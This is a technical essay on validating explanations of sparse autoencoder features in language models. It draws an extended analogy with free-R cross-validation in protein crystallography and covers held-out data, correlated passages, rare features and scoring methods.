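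A claim about a feature's effects can overfit to the interventions that suggested it. Suppose researchers switch off the deadline feature on ten prompts ending in "must be filed by", and each time the network stops predicting a date. They might conclude that the feature makes the network write dates. But on a prompt about a late library book, switching it off might remove the mention of a fine and leave the dates unchanged. The test set has to consist of new interventions, because the claim is about what happens when the activation changes, and more passages in which the feature is active would not test that.

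In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses, and showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In one of their examples, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. A claim fitted only to the brief silencing would wrongly predict that the damage causes a lasting loss of song.

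One advantage of separating the rounds of fitting is that features can be checked against their effects on the network's output. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity* that their sparse autoencoder learned only from activations and did not use those effects, which makes the effects a strong check in Kleywegt's terms.

### Which parts of the procedure correspond

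The sentence resembles an atomic model more closely than the other two fitted objects do. It is the statement that people rely on, and it predicts measurements that others can compare with the real ones. The table shows how far the analogy holds.

| Crystallography | Explaining a feature | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection and its measured amplitude | Passage and its recorded activation | Close | Activations contain no measurement error, and the supply is almost unlimited |
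| Atomic model | Sentence | Close | The purpose is the same, but a sentence has no coordinates |
| Structure-factor calculation | Scorer | Loose | The calculation is a fixed formula, while the scorer is a language model that makes its own mistakes |
| Stereochemical restraints | Preference for simple explanations | Loose | Restraints have target values taken from known structures |
| Number of adjustable parameters | None | Absent | Nothing can take the place of m in the formula for the expected gap |
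| Contribution of every atom to every reflection | None | Absent | A passage tests only the part of the sentence that applies to it |

The last row affects how researchers choose a test set. Because every atom contributes to every reflection, a random tenth of the reflections tests the whole atomic model. A random sample of text doesn't test an explanation of a feature in the same way. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a thousand random passages of 32 tokens will contain about three tokens on which it is active. A badly wrong explanation could therefore agree with nearly all of those passages by predicting that the feature is inactive.

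The scorer is only a loose match for the calculation of amplitudes from an atomic model, because its errors are harder to trace. If the calculated amplitudes are wrong, the fault is almost always in the atomic model, but if the scorer predicts the wrong activations from "references to legal deadlines", either that explanation may be wrong or the scorer may have misjudged whether a passage contains a legal deadline.

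Restraints have a partial counterpart in the work of Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data already in hand. This resembles the balance that refinement strikes between data and geometry, but it is harder to put into practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity (the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it) and note that different measures may rank explanations differently. A preference for short sentences also has nothing behind it like the library of measured bond lengths. If a feature really does respond to deadlines and also to recipes, the preference will favour a wrong answer.

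### The parameter count of a dictionary

A dictionary does have adjustable numbers, so it is possible to compare it with a protein model. Bloom, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, lists a dictionary with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. According to the notes published with the weights, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each activation is a list of 768 numbers and training used 300 million tokens. The encoder and the decoder have separate weights, which gives

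parameters: 2 × 24,576 × 768 ≈ 38 million

data: 300 million × 768 ≈ 230 billion numbers

ratio: 38 million / 230 billion ≈ 0.00016

The protein example in the previous section had 4,000 parameters for 20,000 observations, a ratio of 0.2. The formula for the expected gap gave 1.22 for the protein. For the dictionary it gives

√[(1 + 0.00016) / (1 − 0.00016)] ≈ 1.00016

so the error on new activations should exceed the error on the training activations by about one part in 6,000. A gap this small would be nearly impossible to detect.

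This calculation is only an illustration. The formula assumes that the remaining mismatch is random noise, but activations are exact, and the mismatch is real structure that the dictionary cannot express. The 230 billion numbers are also not independent, because neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations.

Vainsencher and colleagues studied the gap for dictionaries in general, and their result gives less reassurance. They prove an upper limit on the gap that grows roughly with the square root of

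(length of each activation × number of features) / number of activations

Here each activation counts as one observation, not 768. For Bloom's dictionary the fraction is about 0.06. With the constants and a logarithm included, the limit on the gap is at least 0.6, on a scale where a dictionary that reconstructed nothing would have an error of 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a small gap here, although the true gap could be far smaller than the limit, because the limit has to hold for every possible dictionary and every kind of data.

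The overall ratio can also be misleading for rare features. Each feature has 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and one offset, or 1,537 parameters. If a feature is active on ten of the 300 million tokens, those tokens provide 7,680 numbers, and the ratio is 0.2, the same as for the protein. Such a feature could easily fit chance details of its ten examples, and the average error would hardly change. A test set of a million random tokens would probably never activate it. *Towards Principled Evaluations* discards features that are active less than once per million activations. In Bloom's training data, a feature at that cut-off would be active on 300 tokens and have a ratio of about 0.007.

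### Reconstruction error on new activations

Published results mostly agree with the small gap that the parameter count suggests, but direct comparisons are hard to find, partly because of how researchers train these dictionaries. For example, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) use each activation only once in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. With this kind of training, the program computes the error on each batch of activations before adjusting the weights to it, so the training error is already an error on new data and there is no gap to report.

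Bricken and colleagues write that standard dictionary learning, an older approach, had "significant issues with overfitting". This was part of the background to their choice of a simple sparse autoencoder, which they could train on 8 billion examples. Language models themselves can also overfit when their training data is repeated. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), more passes over the same text kept lowering the training error, but the error on held-out text eventually rose.

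Sparse autoencoders seem to tolerate more repetition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used 5 to 50 million activations and made one to three passes over them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made 100 passes over the activations from a set of training images, and its dictionary of 8,192 features still captured 99.78% of the variance on the test images.

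In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested the effect of repeating training activations from the language model Llama-3.1 8B. They held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many of the activations were distinct. They then measured how well each dictionary reconstructed activations from a million tokens that were in none of the training sets. A dictionary of about 16,000 features explained 63.9% of the variance when trained on 128 million activations used once each, and 58.0% when trained on one million activations used 128 times each.

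The parameter count can be checked against this result. Each activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the dictionary has about 134 million weights, and a million activations provide about 4.1 billion numbers. The ratio of weights to data is 0.033, so by the crystallographic formula the squared error on new data should be about 3% higher than with unlimited data. But the unexplained variance rose from 36.1% to 42.0%, an increase of 16%.

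Koriagin and colleagues suggest a reason that has little to do with noise, which is that a dictionary cannot learn a feature absent from its training data, and repeating the data does not help. A random sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of missing a feature that occurs on one token in a million, and a parameter count does not reflect this risk.

The problem disappears with more data. A dictionary of the same size, trained on 20 million distinct activations used 64 times each, came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance for that amount of training. The ratio of parameters to data was about 0.0016, at which the formula also predicts almost no loss. These are single training runs without error bars, but the pattern was similar in three layers of Llama and in three sizes of Qwen3. At the scale researchers normally use for training, a dictionary is therefore likely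 to reconstruct new activations about as well as those it was trained on.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A dictionary can fit both sets of activations well and still have the wrong features, unlike the Protein Data Bank entry 1zff, which fitted both sets of reflections poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that a dictionary of incorrect features can reconstruct activations better than the correct one. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They then trained a sparse autoencoder that could use only five features at a time, and compared it with a dictionary containing the 50 correct features under the same limit. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one, because it blended features that tend to occur together, so each of its five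 active features could represent several of the correct ones.

New data would not reveal that features have been blended, because features that tend to occur together in the training data will tend to do so in the test data too. The blended features give better reconstructions than the correct ones, whereas a protein chain traced backwards fits the test reflections poorly.

A small example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, shows that even a perfect reconstruction can be misleading. Three true features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the network stores them in only two numbers, with the third feature subtracted from the second:

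stored activation: (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)

The autoencoder recovers the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reproduce the stored activation exactly, since 0.2 − 0 is also 0.2. Yet the strongest feature now appears weak, and another appears inactive. Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of error goes away when the true features are extremely sparse, so that two of them are hardly ever active together. It is uncertain how close real language models come to this condition.

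Nobody knows the true features of a real network, but researchers can check whether two dictionaries agree. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with 5 million tokens and closer with 25 million. They then paired each dictionary's features with those of the reference and counted a pair as shared only if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions were both closely aligned (cosine similarity above 0.7).

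| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK design | Shared features, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Earlier work found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features, so some of this disagreement would remain with any amount of data. But the share rises steadily with more data, so much of the disagreement at 5 million tokens comes from having too little. Reconstruction error barely reflected this disagreement. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial data with 256 known features, where autoencoders quickly learned to reconstruct the data but aligned with the true features only slowly and incompletely.

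Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had looked for an equivalent of test error to guide their work but found nothing satisfactory. Held-out reconstruction error is easy to compute and can show that a dictionary was trained on too little data. But it is poor evidence about any single feature, and it does not test the explanation later written for that feature.

### The freedom of a sentence

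The sentence explaining a feature needs its own test, and the lack of a parameter count matters more here. A sentence has no numbers to adjust, so its freedom to fit the data comes from the other descriptions the explainer could have written, such as "court documents", "dates" or "formal obligations".

The number of possible sentences gives a rough idea of how much data this choice requires. Suppose there are a million reasonable sentences, only one of which is right, and each wrong one has an even chance of agreeing with the feature on any given passage. Ten passages would leave about 1,000 wrong sentences that agree with all of them. Twenty would leave about one, and forty would almost certainly leave none.

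The same calculation works in bits, the unit of one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measures of simplicity. Picking one sentence out of a million takes about 20 bits, and learning whether the feature is active in a passage provides at most one bit. The number of bits needed to pick a sentence is the closest equivalent to a parameter count, but nobody knows the right number to use. A language model is much more likely to produce some sentences than others, so it doesn't choose evenly among a million, and a different explainer would favor different sentences. The number also grows if a researcher asks for several sentences and keeps the best.

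Real sentences are also much harder to tell apart than this calculation assumes. Forty passages from court documents would not separate "legal deadlines" from "deadlines of any kind", and if all forty activate the feature, even "written English" fits them all. A test set can distinguish two sentences only if it includes passages on which their predictions differ, such as the one about the library book.

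## Choosing held-out examples that are independent of the evidence

A test set can expose overfitting only if fitting the working set does not automatically fit the test set. For the free R value, the test reflections must therefore not be correlated with the working ones. If they are, refinement will improve the agreement with both, whether or not the atoms are getting closer to their true positions.

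Passages of text can be correlated too. Suppose the explainer has read "File an answer within 21 days of service" in one summons, and the test set contains another summons with the same sentence. The explanation "references to legal deadlines" will fit that test passage without being tested on anything new.

### Linked reflections in crystals

Fabiola, Korostelev and Chapman (2006), in *Bias in cross-validated free R factors*, showed that the reflections from a protein crystal are never completely independent. One reason is the disordered water and other loose material between the molecules, which filled 39 to 67% of the six crystals they studied. This material makes the repeating unit larger than the molecule, and a larger unit produces more reflections. The extra reflections add nothing to the description of the molecule, so some of the information in the reflections must be repeated. The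 overlap is strongest between close neighbours in the diffraction pattern.

Repeated copies of a molecule have a larger effect. The repeating unit often contains several copies of the same protein in different orientations, which crystallographers call non-crystallographic symmetry. The copies scatter X-rays identically apart from the rotation, so the amplitude at one place in the pattern gives information about the amplitudes at the rotated places. A crystal with 15 copies produces about 15 times as many reflections as a crystal with one, although both have only one structure to find.

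A formula from 1962 estimates how strongly two reflections are linked, on the crude assumption that the molecule is a sphere of radius r:

G = 3(sin x − x cos x) / x³, where x = 2πHr

Here H is the distance between the two reflections in the diffraction pattern. G is 1 when the distance is zero, drops to 0 when Hr reaches about 0.72, and oscillates weakly after that. Based on this, Fabiola and colleagues chose a cut-off for Hr and removed from the working set every reflection closer than the cut-off to a test reflection or to one of its rotated positions.

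To find out how much the links matter, they set aside three test sets before refinement:

- T1 was an ordinary test set, with its neighbours left in the working set.
- T2 followed the same selection criteria as T1, but they removed its neighbours and rotated counterparts from the working set.
- T3 was a fixed random set. It served as a check that refinements with different working sets were equally good.

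The same refined model predicted both T1 and T2, so a consistent difference between their free R values had to come from the neighbours and not from the quality of the model. The results, in percent, were:

| Structure | Copies | R | Free R, neighbours kept (T1) | Free R, neighbours removed (T2) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adenylate kinase | 1 | 16.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 0.4 |
| Arginine kinase | 1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 0.7 |
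| Adeno-associated virus 2 | 180 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 3.1 |

For the two enzymes, the bias is about half a percentage point. This is small compared with the free R value, but Fabiola and colleagues point out that it would hide a fifth of a typical 2.5-point gap between R and free R. For the virus, the ordinary free R value was only 0.3 points above R, which suggested almost no overfitting. Many virus crystallographers, including Chapman, had taken such small gaps as a sign that their models were sound. With the neighbours removed, the gap was 3.4 points.

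These differences are barely statistically significant because each test set had 200 reflections or fewer. A simulation with arginine kinase, in which the true structure was known, gives stronger evidence. Removing the neighbours raised the free R value from 7.2% to 8.3%, even though the error in the atomic positions was 0.125 Å with or without them.

The links can also lead to bad decisions. Fabiola and colleagues refined a rhinovirus structure with 15 copies, putting increasing weight on the diffraction data. The free R value should have started to rise once the model was matching noise, but it kept falling, even when bond lengths were typically off by 0.8 Å, about half the length of a carbon-carbon bond. After they removed enough neighbours, the free R value had a clear minimum, at a weight that kept bond lengths within about 0.003 Å of their ideal values.

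Removing neighbours uses up a lot of data. Each test reflection has about 20 neighbours in a typical protein crystal without repeated copies, so removing the neighbours of a 5% test set could in principle remove the entire working set. Fabiola and colleagues mostly used test sets of about 1%. With many copies, even that would remove too much data, so they took the test reflections from thin shells, which are narrow bands of resolution. Most neighbours of a test reflection are then test reflections themselves, and only a margin on each side of the shell has to be removed. Existing programs could pick thin shells, but without wide enough margins the bias remained.

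For the viruses, margins wide enough to remove most of the bias would have excluded 40–50% of the data. A narrower margin kept about 90% of the data and removed only a third of the bias, but this was enough to find a good weight. A partly independent test set can therefore be good enough to choose between refinements, even if its free R value is too low to be an absolute measure of quality.

Twinning, in which crystals grow together in different orientations so that their diffraction patterns overlap, also links reflections in a similar way. According to the tutorial for the refinement program Phenix, quoted by Engin Özkan (2021) on a crystallographers' mailing list, the program keeps reflections related by twinning in the same set by assigning test reflections based on the highest possible symmetry of the lattice.

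### Linked passages in text

There is no formula like G for text, but the sources of the links are fairly clear. The simplest links are copies. A large collection of web pages can contain the same press release or terms of service hundreds of times, sometimes with only a name changed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes an experiment that trains classifiers on features and guards against copies by removing duplicate texts, including any test text that also appears in the training data.

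Passages from the same document are related even if they share no sentences. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used pipeline from the research group EleutherAI that divides text into pieces of 256 tokens. A court judgment of 2,000 tokens would give about eight pieces, all with the same parties, subject and style. Overlapping pieces would be worse, because the same sentence could appear in both the working set and the test set.

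Different documents can also share a template. Many code files, for example, start with the same licence notice. When Karvonen and colleagues tested whether features could identify programming languages, they cut the first 150 characters from every file, which they called a "crude attempt" to avoid these notices. Court forms, recipes and weather reports also have templates, but these are harder to remove because the repeated wording is spread through the text.

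An invented test of "references to legal deadlines" shows how much such links could matter:

| Active test passages | Number | Correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| From the same summons template as the explainer's examples | 12 | 12 |
| From other documents | 8 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 16 |

The explanation seems to be right 80% of the time, but on passages that are really new it is right only 50% of the time.

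A researcher could measure this bias in text by repeating the comparison of T1 and T2. They would write one explanation and score it on two test sets. The first set would come from documents that also supplied passages to the explainer. The second would come from documents that supplied none and share no long run of words with the documents used for the first. If the two sets were otherwise similar in passage type and activation strength, the difference between the scores would estimate the bias.

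Links also make a test set smaller than it looks. Fabiola and colleagues estimated that 115,000 working reflections from rhinovirus were worth only about 3,800 independent ones. For n passages that come in groups of m from the same document, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent passages as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same document. With 50 passages, ten from each of five documents, and a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is 50/5.5, or about nine. *Massive Activations* avoids overstating its precision in this way when it calculates how far two dictionaries agree on their most important features. It draws 75 whole articles at random, with replacement, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the result varies.

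### Splits used in automated interpretability

In an early attempt to explain a whole network automatically, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, they ran the network on 50,000 examples and based each explanation on the 20 with the highest activations, because this worked better than using random examples. Each explanation therefore drew on only 0.04% of the examples, a tiny part of the neuron's behaviour.

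More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that each accounted for most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior". The company warned that explanations with high scores could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only described a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later reported a precision of 0.64 for the explanations that GPT-4 rated best, meaning that about a third of the activations they predicted did not occur.

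More recent studies differ in how much text they search, which passages they test on, and how they separate the test passages from the explainer's:

| Study | Text | Active test passages per feature | Other test passages per feature | Unit of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 2 million tokens | 4, mostly strong | 10 random | Passage |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 100, spread evenly over weak and strong activations | 100 inactive | Passage |
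| *Massive Activations* | About 500,000 tokens for explaining and 500,000 for testing | Up to 50, weak and strong | Up to 50 random inactive and up to 50 harder inactive | Article |

When a test has only four active passages, one mistake changes the share that an explanation catches by 25 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues average over 1,000 features to compare dictionaries, and a small test per feature may be enough for that purpose. But four passages are too few to judge whether the explanation "references to legal deadlines" is right for one feature.

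Including weak activations in the held-out set also matters. Paulo and colleagues wrote some explanations from only the strongest examples and others from examples across the whole range. Explanations written from the strongest examples were more specific and better at rejecting inactive passages, but they missed more of the weak activations. Testing only on strong activations would have hidden this weakness. Explanations written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

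*Massive Activations* separates its data most cleanly of the three studies. All its articles for explaining and testing come from outside the text used to train its dictionaries, and it uses a separate set of articles to rank features by importance. Even the boundaries between weak and strong activations come from the explanation articles. But all the text comes from Wikipedia, where articles on footballers or villages often follow a common format, so articles in different sets can still share a template.

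The harder inactive passages are the most useful part of that design. An example from EleutherAI shows why they are needed. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but fifty random inactive passages might not contain "stop" at all, so the test would miss the mistake. A passage containing "the bus stop" would reveal it.

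*Massive Activations* finds such passages automatically. For each feature, it looks for other features with similar directions in the dictionary and takes passages where one of these is active but the feature itself is not. Its score is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5. The study averages scores over 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models. When the model Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral scored them, the mean over the eight models was 0.79 with random inactive passages and 0.68 with the harder ones found through similar features. With the roles reversed, the means were 0.76 and 0.68.

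More than a third of the apparent advantage over guessing therefore disappeared in the first case, and about a third in the second. Overly broad explanations probably account for some of this loss. But a dictionary may also split one concept between two similar features, and then the scorer could not use any description of the concept to tell their passages apart. The scorer may also make more mistakes simply because the passages are harder.

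### Rare features and the supply of text

Interpretability researchers can easily get more text, so they can discard every document that resembles one given to the explainer and still have plenty left. They therefore have little reason to accept the partial remedies that virus crystallographers needed.

Having a language model read the test passages costs more than finding them, but not much. Paulo and colleagues estimated that judging 100 passages for each of 100,000 features would cost $588 with Llama 70b, or about 0.6 cents per feature. Ten times as many passages would cost about 6 cents per feature, which is affordable for any feature that someone intends to rely on.

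Unlike reflections, most passages provide no information about what is being tested, so the difficulty is finding those that do. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, finding 50 activations takes about 5 million random tokens. In the collections above, it would be active about 5 times in 500,000 tokens, 20 times in 2 million and 100 times in 10 million.

Even these figures are optimistic, because activations cluster. A document that mentions one deadline often mentions several. If each relevant document contained five activations, 5 million tokens would yield 50 activations from ten documents. Finding 50 activations that each came from a different document would take about 25 million tokens.

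Paulo and colleagues ran into this limit with a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B. In their sample of 10 million tokens, an average of 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. For a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features, around 10% were active fewer than 200 times. Average scores for large dictionaries can therefore leave out many of the rarest features, which are also the most likely to have fitted chance details of their training data. For these features it is particularly important to use text that was not in the dictionary's training set, because a search of the training text may return only the few passages that shaped the feature.

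Researchers usually deal with rarity by searching a large amount of text for active passages and mixing them with a similar number of inactive ones. This is efficient, but it makes the feature look far more common than it is. Suppose an explanation correctly picks out 90% of active passages and wrongly picks out 2% of inactive ones:

| | 50 active and 50 inactive passages | A million random passages of 32 tokens |
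|---|---|---|
| Active passages | 50 | 320 |
| Correctly picked out | 45 | 288 |
| Wrongly picked out | 1 | About 20,000 |
| Share of picks that are correct | 98% | 1.4% |

The second column assumes a feature that is active on one token in 100,000. A balanced test would give this explanation an excellent score, but someone who used it to find the feature in ordinary text would be wrong almost every time. Revealing this problem requires testing on thousands of inactive passages, or at least separately estimating how often the explanation wrongly predicts activation in random text.

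Searching by activation also cannot find passages where the feature should be active but is not. Sparse autoencoders often have such gaps. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for words starting with "s" that fails to activate on "short" or "small" because more specific features activate on those words instead. This is called absorption, and it happens because training penalises an autoencoder for using two features where one would do. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on 95% of the tokens starting with "S" and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

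If a feature responds to words that start with "s" but not to "short" or "small", a test set of active passages and random inactive ones would contain very few of these exceptions, and the explanation "words starting with s" would look almost perfect. The researcher can find the exceptions by collecting words that start with "s" without looking at the activations. If each word has a 5% chance of being an exception, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. The sample has to contain many different words, because fifty copies of "said" would include no exceptions.

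For the deadline feature, a researcher can search for passages about deadlines by meaning, perhaps with another language model, and then check whether the feature is active on them. A thorough test set therefore contains both passages chosen because the feature is active and passages chosen because the explanation predicts it should be.

### Text of a different kind

Test passages can be independent of those the explainer saw and still all come from the same kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model, and found the ones that most strongly activated individual neurons. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

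Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection described. Among the Quora questions, the examples that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among the question-answering passages, they were sentences about historical events that began with a date. In the novels, they were sentences such as "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat and spoke into the receiver".

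Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's strongest examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples and in 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's patterns differed between collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

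A held-out test on Quora alone would probably have missed this. The explanation "questions about the meaning of songs" could predict the strongest activations of neuron 221 on thousands of new Quora questions and still be useless on Wikipedia. It would fail because the conditions changed, as with the spring that bends out of shape under forty weights, which is different from overfitting in the strict sense.

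Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. The four collections occupy different regions of its activation space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but each collection has its own set of them. This would also explain why random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases.

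Some directions had a consistent meaning within a single collection. In the novels, 27% of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more common or less common as the activation rose. The figure was 23% in the question-answering passages, and only 7.4% of the pairs showed a steady trend in both collections.

These results are about BERT's neurons and may not carry over to every unit in newer networks. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word should be less prone to the illusion. Its strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of the datasets that make up the Pile, a large, varied text collection. But examples from only two datasets are weak evidence of generality, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest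 activations in only one kind of text.

Another response is to let a neuron have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a first explanation into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and treats each group as its own target for interpretation. In one example, a neuron responds both to causes and to certain uses of prepositions. This approach suits a neuron like 221, but every added meaning makes it easier to fit the explanation to the working set, so each meaning needs its own held-out passages.

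Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to have one meaning each, so they should be less affected. The available results are only partly reassuring. Paulo and colleagues found that their scores were similar whether they used the text collection on which a dictionary had been trained or a different one. In their study of transcoders, they also trained some dictionaries on RedPajama and tested the explanations on FineWeb.

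However, a feature can be inactive throughout a different set of texts, which leaves no activations for an explanation to predict. In the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features were never active on RedPajama, but only 1% were never active on a version of the Pile, which was closer to the dictionary's training data. Paulo and colleagues took the comparison with the smaller dictionary as a sign that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training data. Passage length also mattered, as only 5% of the features were never active when they used passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training.

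The average score can therefore stay stable even if some features exist only for one kind of text. It would be more informative to write each explanation from one collection of text, test it on another, and report the result for each feature. This would repeat the BERT experiment for sparse autoencoders, using scores instead of the annotators' impressions.

### Matching the test set to the claim

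How different the test passages should be depends on what the explanation is meant to cover. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should state which kinds of variation matter for a question and then test them. As an example, they say researchers often study models trained mostly on English and then make claims about language models in general.

For feature explanations, this suggests a simple rule: hold out whole units of whatever the claim is meant to generalise over. If the claim is about new documents, the researcher should hold out whole documents, and if it is about new languages, whole languages. The rule would give these test sets for the deadline feature:

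| Claim | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to deadlines in these court records | Whole documents, with copies and shared templates removed | New judgments from the same courts |
| It responds to deadlines in English text | Whole sources | Library rules, emails and novels |
| It responds to deadlines in any language | Whole languages | Contracts in French and Chinese |
| It responds to deadlines but not to dates in general | Inactive passages that nearly fit | "The court sat on 1 March" |
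| It responds to every deadline | Passages chosen by meaning, whatever the activation | Deadlines without a date or number |

If several claims apply at once, the test set needs passages for each. Someone who wants to use the feature to monitor emails for missed deadlines needs emails in the test set, even if the explanation has passed a test on a hundred thousand court records.

A researcher with only a few sources can hold out each one in turn, much as crystallographers do for R-complete. If the sources were court records, emails, novels and news articles, the explainer would write four explanations, each from three of the sources, and the scorer would test each explanation on the source left out. Since the four explanations may differ, this tests the method of writing explanations more than any single explanation.

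Scores for different sources should be reported separately. An explanation that is right on 95% of passages from court records and 55% of passages from emails would average 75%, which is far from its accuracy on either source. If an explanation based on court records fails on new court records, it has probably overfitted. If it succeeds on those but fails on emails, it may only need a narrower scope, such as "deadlines in legal documents".

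## Scoring an explanation on held-out examples

After choosing the test passages, a researcher has to turn the explanation into predictions and compare them with the recorded activations. For crystallographers, the equivalent step is arithmetic. If two identical atoms lie a distance Δx apart along one axis of the repeating unit, the amplitude they produce in reflection h is

2f |cos(πhΔx)|

where f is the strength with which each atom scatters X-rays. With f = 6, h = 1 and Δx = 0.25, the amplitude is 8.5. Moving one atom so that Δx = 0.30 changes it to 7.1. A protein needs a much longer sum, but every laboratory that works it out gets the same amplitudes.

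Two scorers given the explanation "references to legal deadlines" may disagree on whether returning a library book within 21 days counts. A scorer also uses knowledge that is not in the explanation. It may recognize "within 21 days of service" as court language, which helps a correct explanation score well. It may also predict by default that features respond more to nouns and numbers than to words like "the", and those predictions will partly match the activations whatever the explanation is. The score therefore depends on the explanation, the scorer and the test items, and separating their effects requires controls.

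*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check that comes closer to a fixed formula. Language models converted the explanations of some features into regular expressions, search patterns that a computer applies mechanically. The researchers then compared the matches with the activations. About half of the explanations were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. This approach suits features that respond to particular words, but it would be hard to write a search pattern that finds every mention of a deadline.

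### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two scoring systems dominate current practice. OpenAI's uses simulation, and EleutherAI's Delphi made scoring much cheaper, mainly by using detection.

In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â:

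r = Σ (a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[Σ (a − mean a)² · Σ (â − mean â)²]

An invented example with six tokens shows how it works:

| Token | Appeal | no | later | than | 30 | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Prediction | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Both rows have a mean of 4. The products of the deviations add up to 36, and the squared deviations add up to 40 and 58, so r is 36/√(40 × 58), or 0.75. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Doubling every prediction or adding 3 to each would leave the score unchanged. The R value's scale factor k allows for the doubling but not for the added constant, so simulation is the more lenient comparison.

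Detection only requires a yes or no for each passage: is the feature active anywhere in it? Fuzzing shows the scorer a passage with some tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In active passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in inactive passages they are on other tokens. A common way to score both tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

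Guessing and always answering "no" both score 0.5. The table shows possible answers for the explanation "references to legal deadlines", with the marks for fuzzing in bold. As before, the feature really responds to deadlines of any kind that include a date or a number.

| Passage | Active? | Detection answer | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant must give notice **by 1 March** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
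| Appeal **no later than 30 June** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Return the library book **within 21 days** | Yes | No | No |
| The **court** sat for three days in **Leeds** | No | No | No |
| Stir **the** sauce for **ten** minutes | No | No | No |
| **The** limitation period **has** expired | No | Yes | No |

Detection scores ½ (2/3 + 2/3), or 0.67, and fuzzing scores ½ (2/3 + 3/3), or 0.83. The difference comes from the last passage, which mentions a legal deadline without a date. The explanation wrongly predicts an activation there, which lowers the detection score. The fuzzing score is unaffected because the marked words happen to be "the" and "has", which the scorer would reject under almost any explanation.

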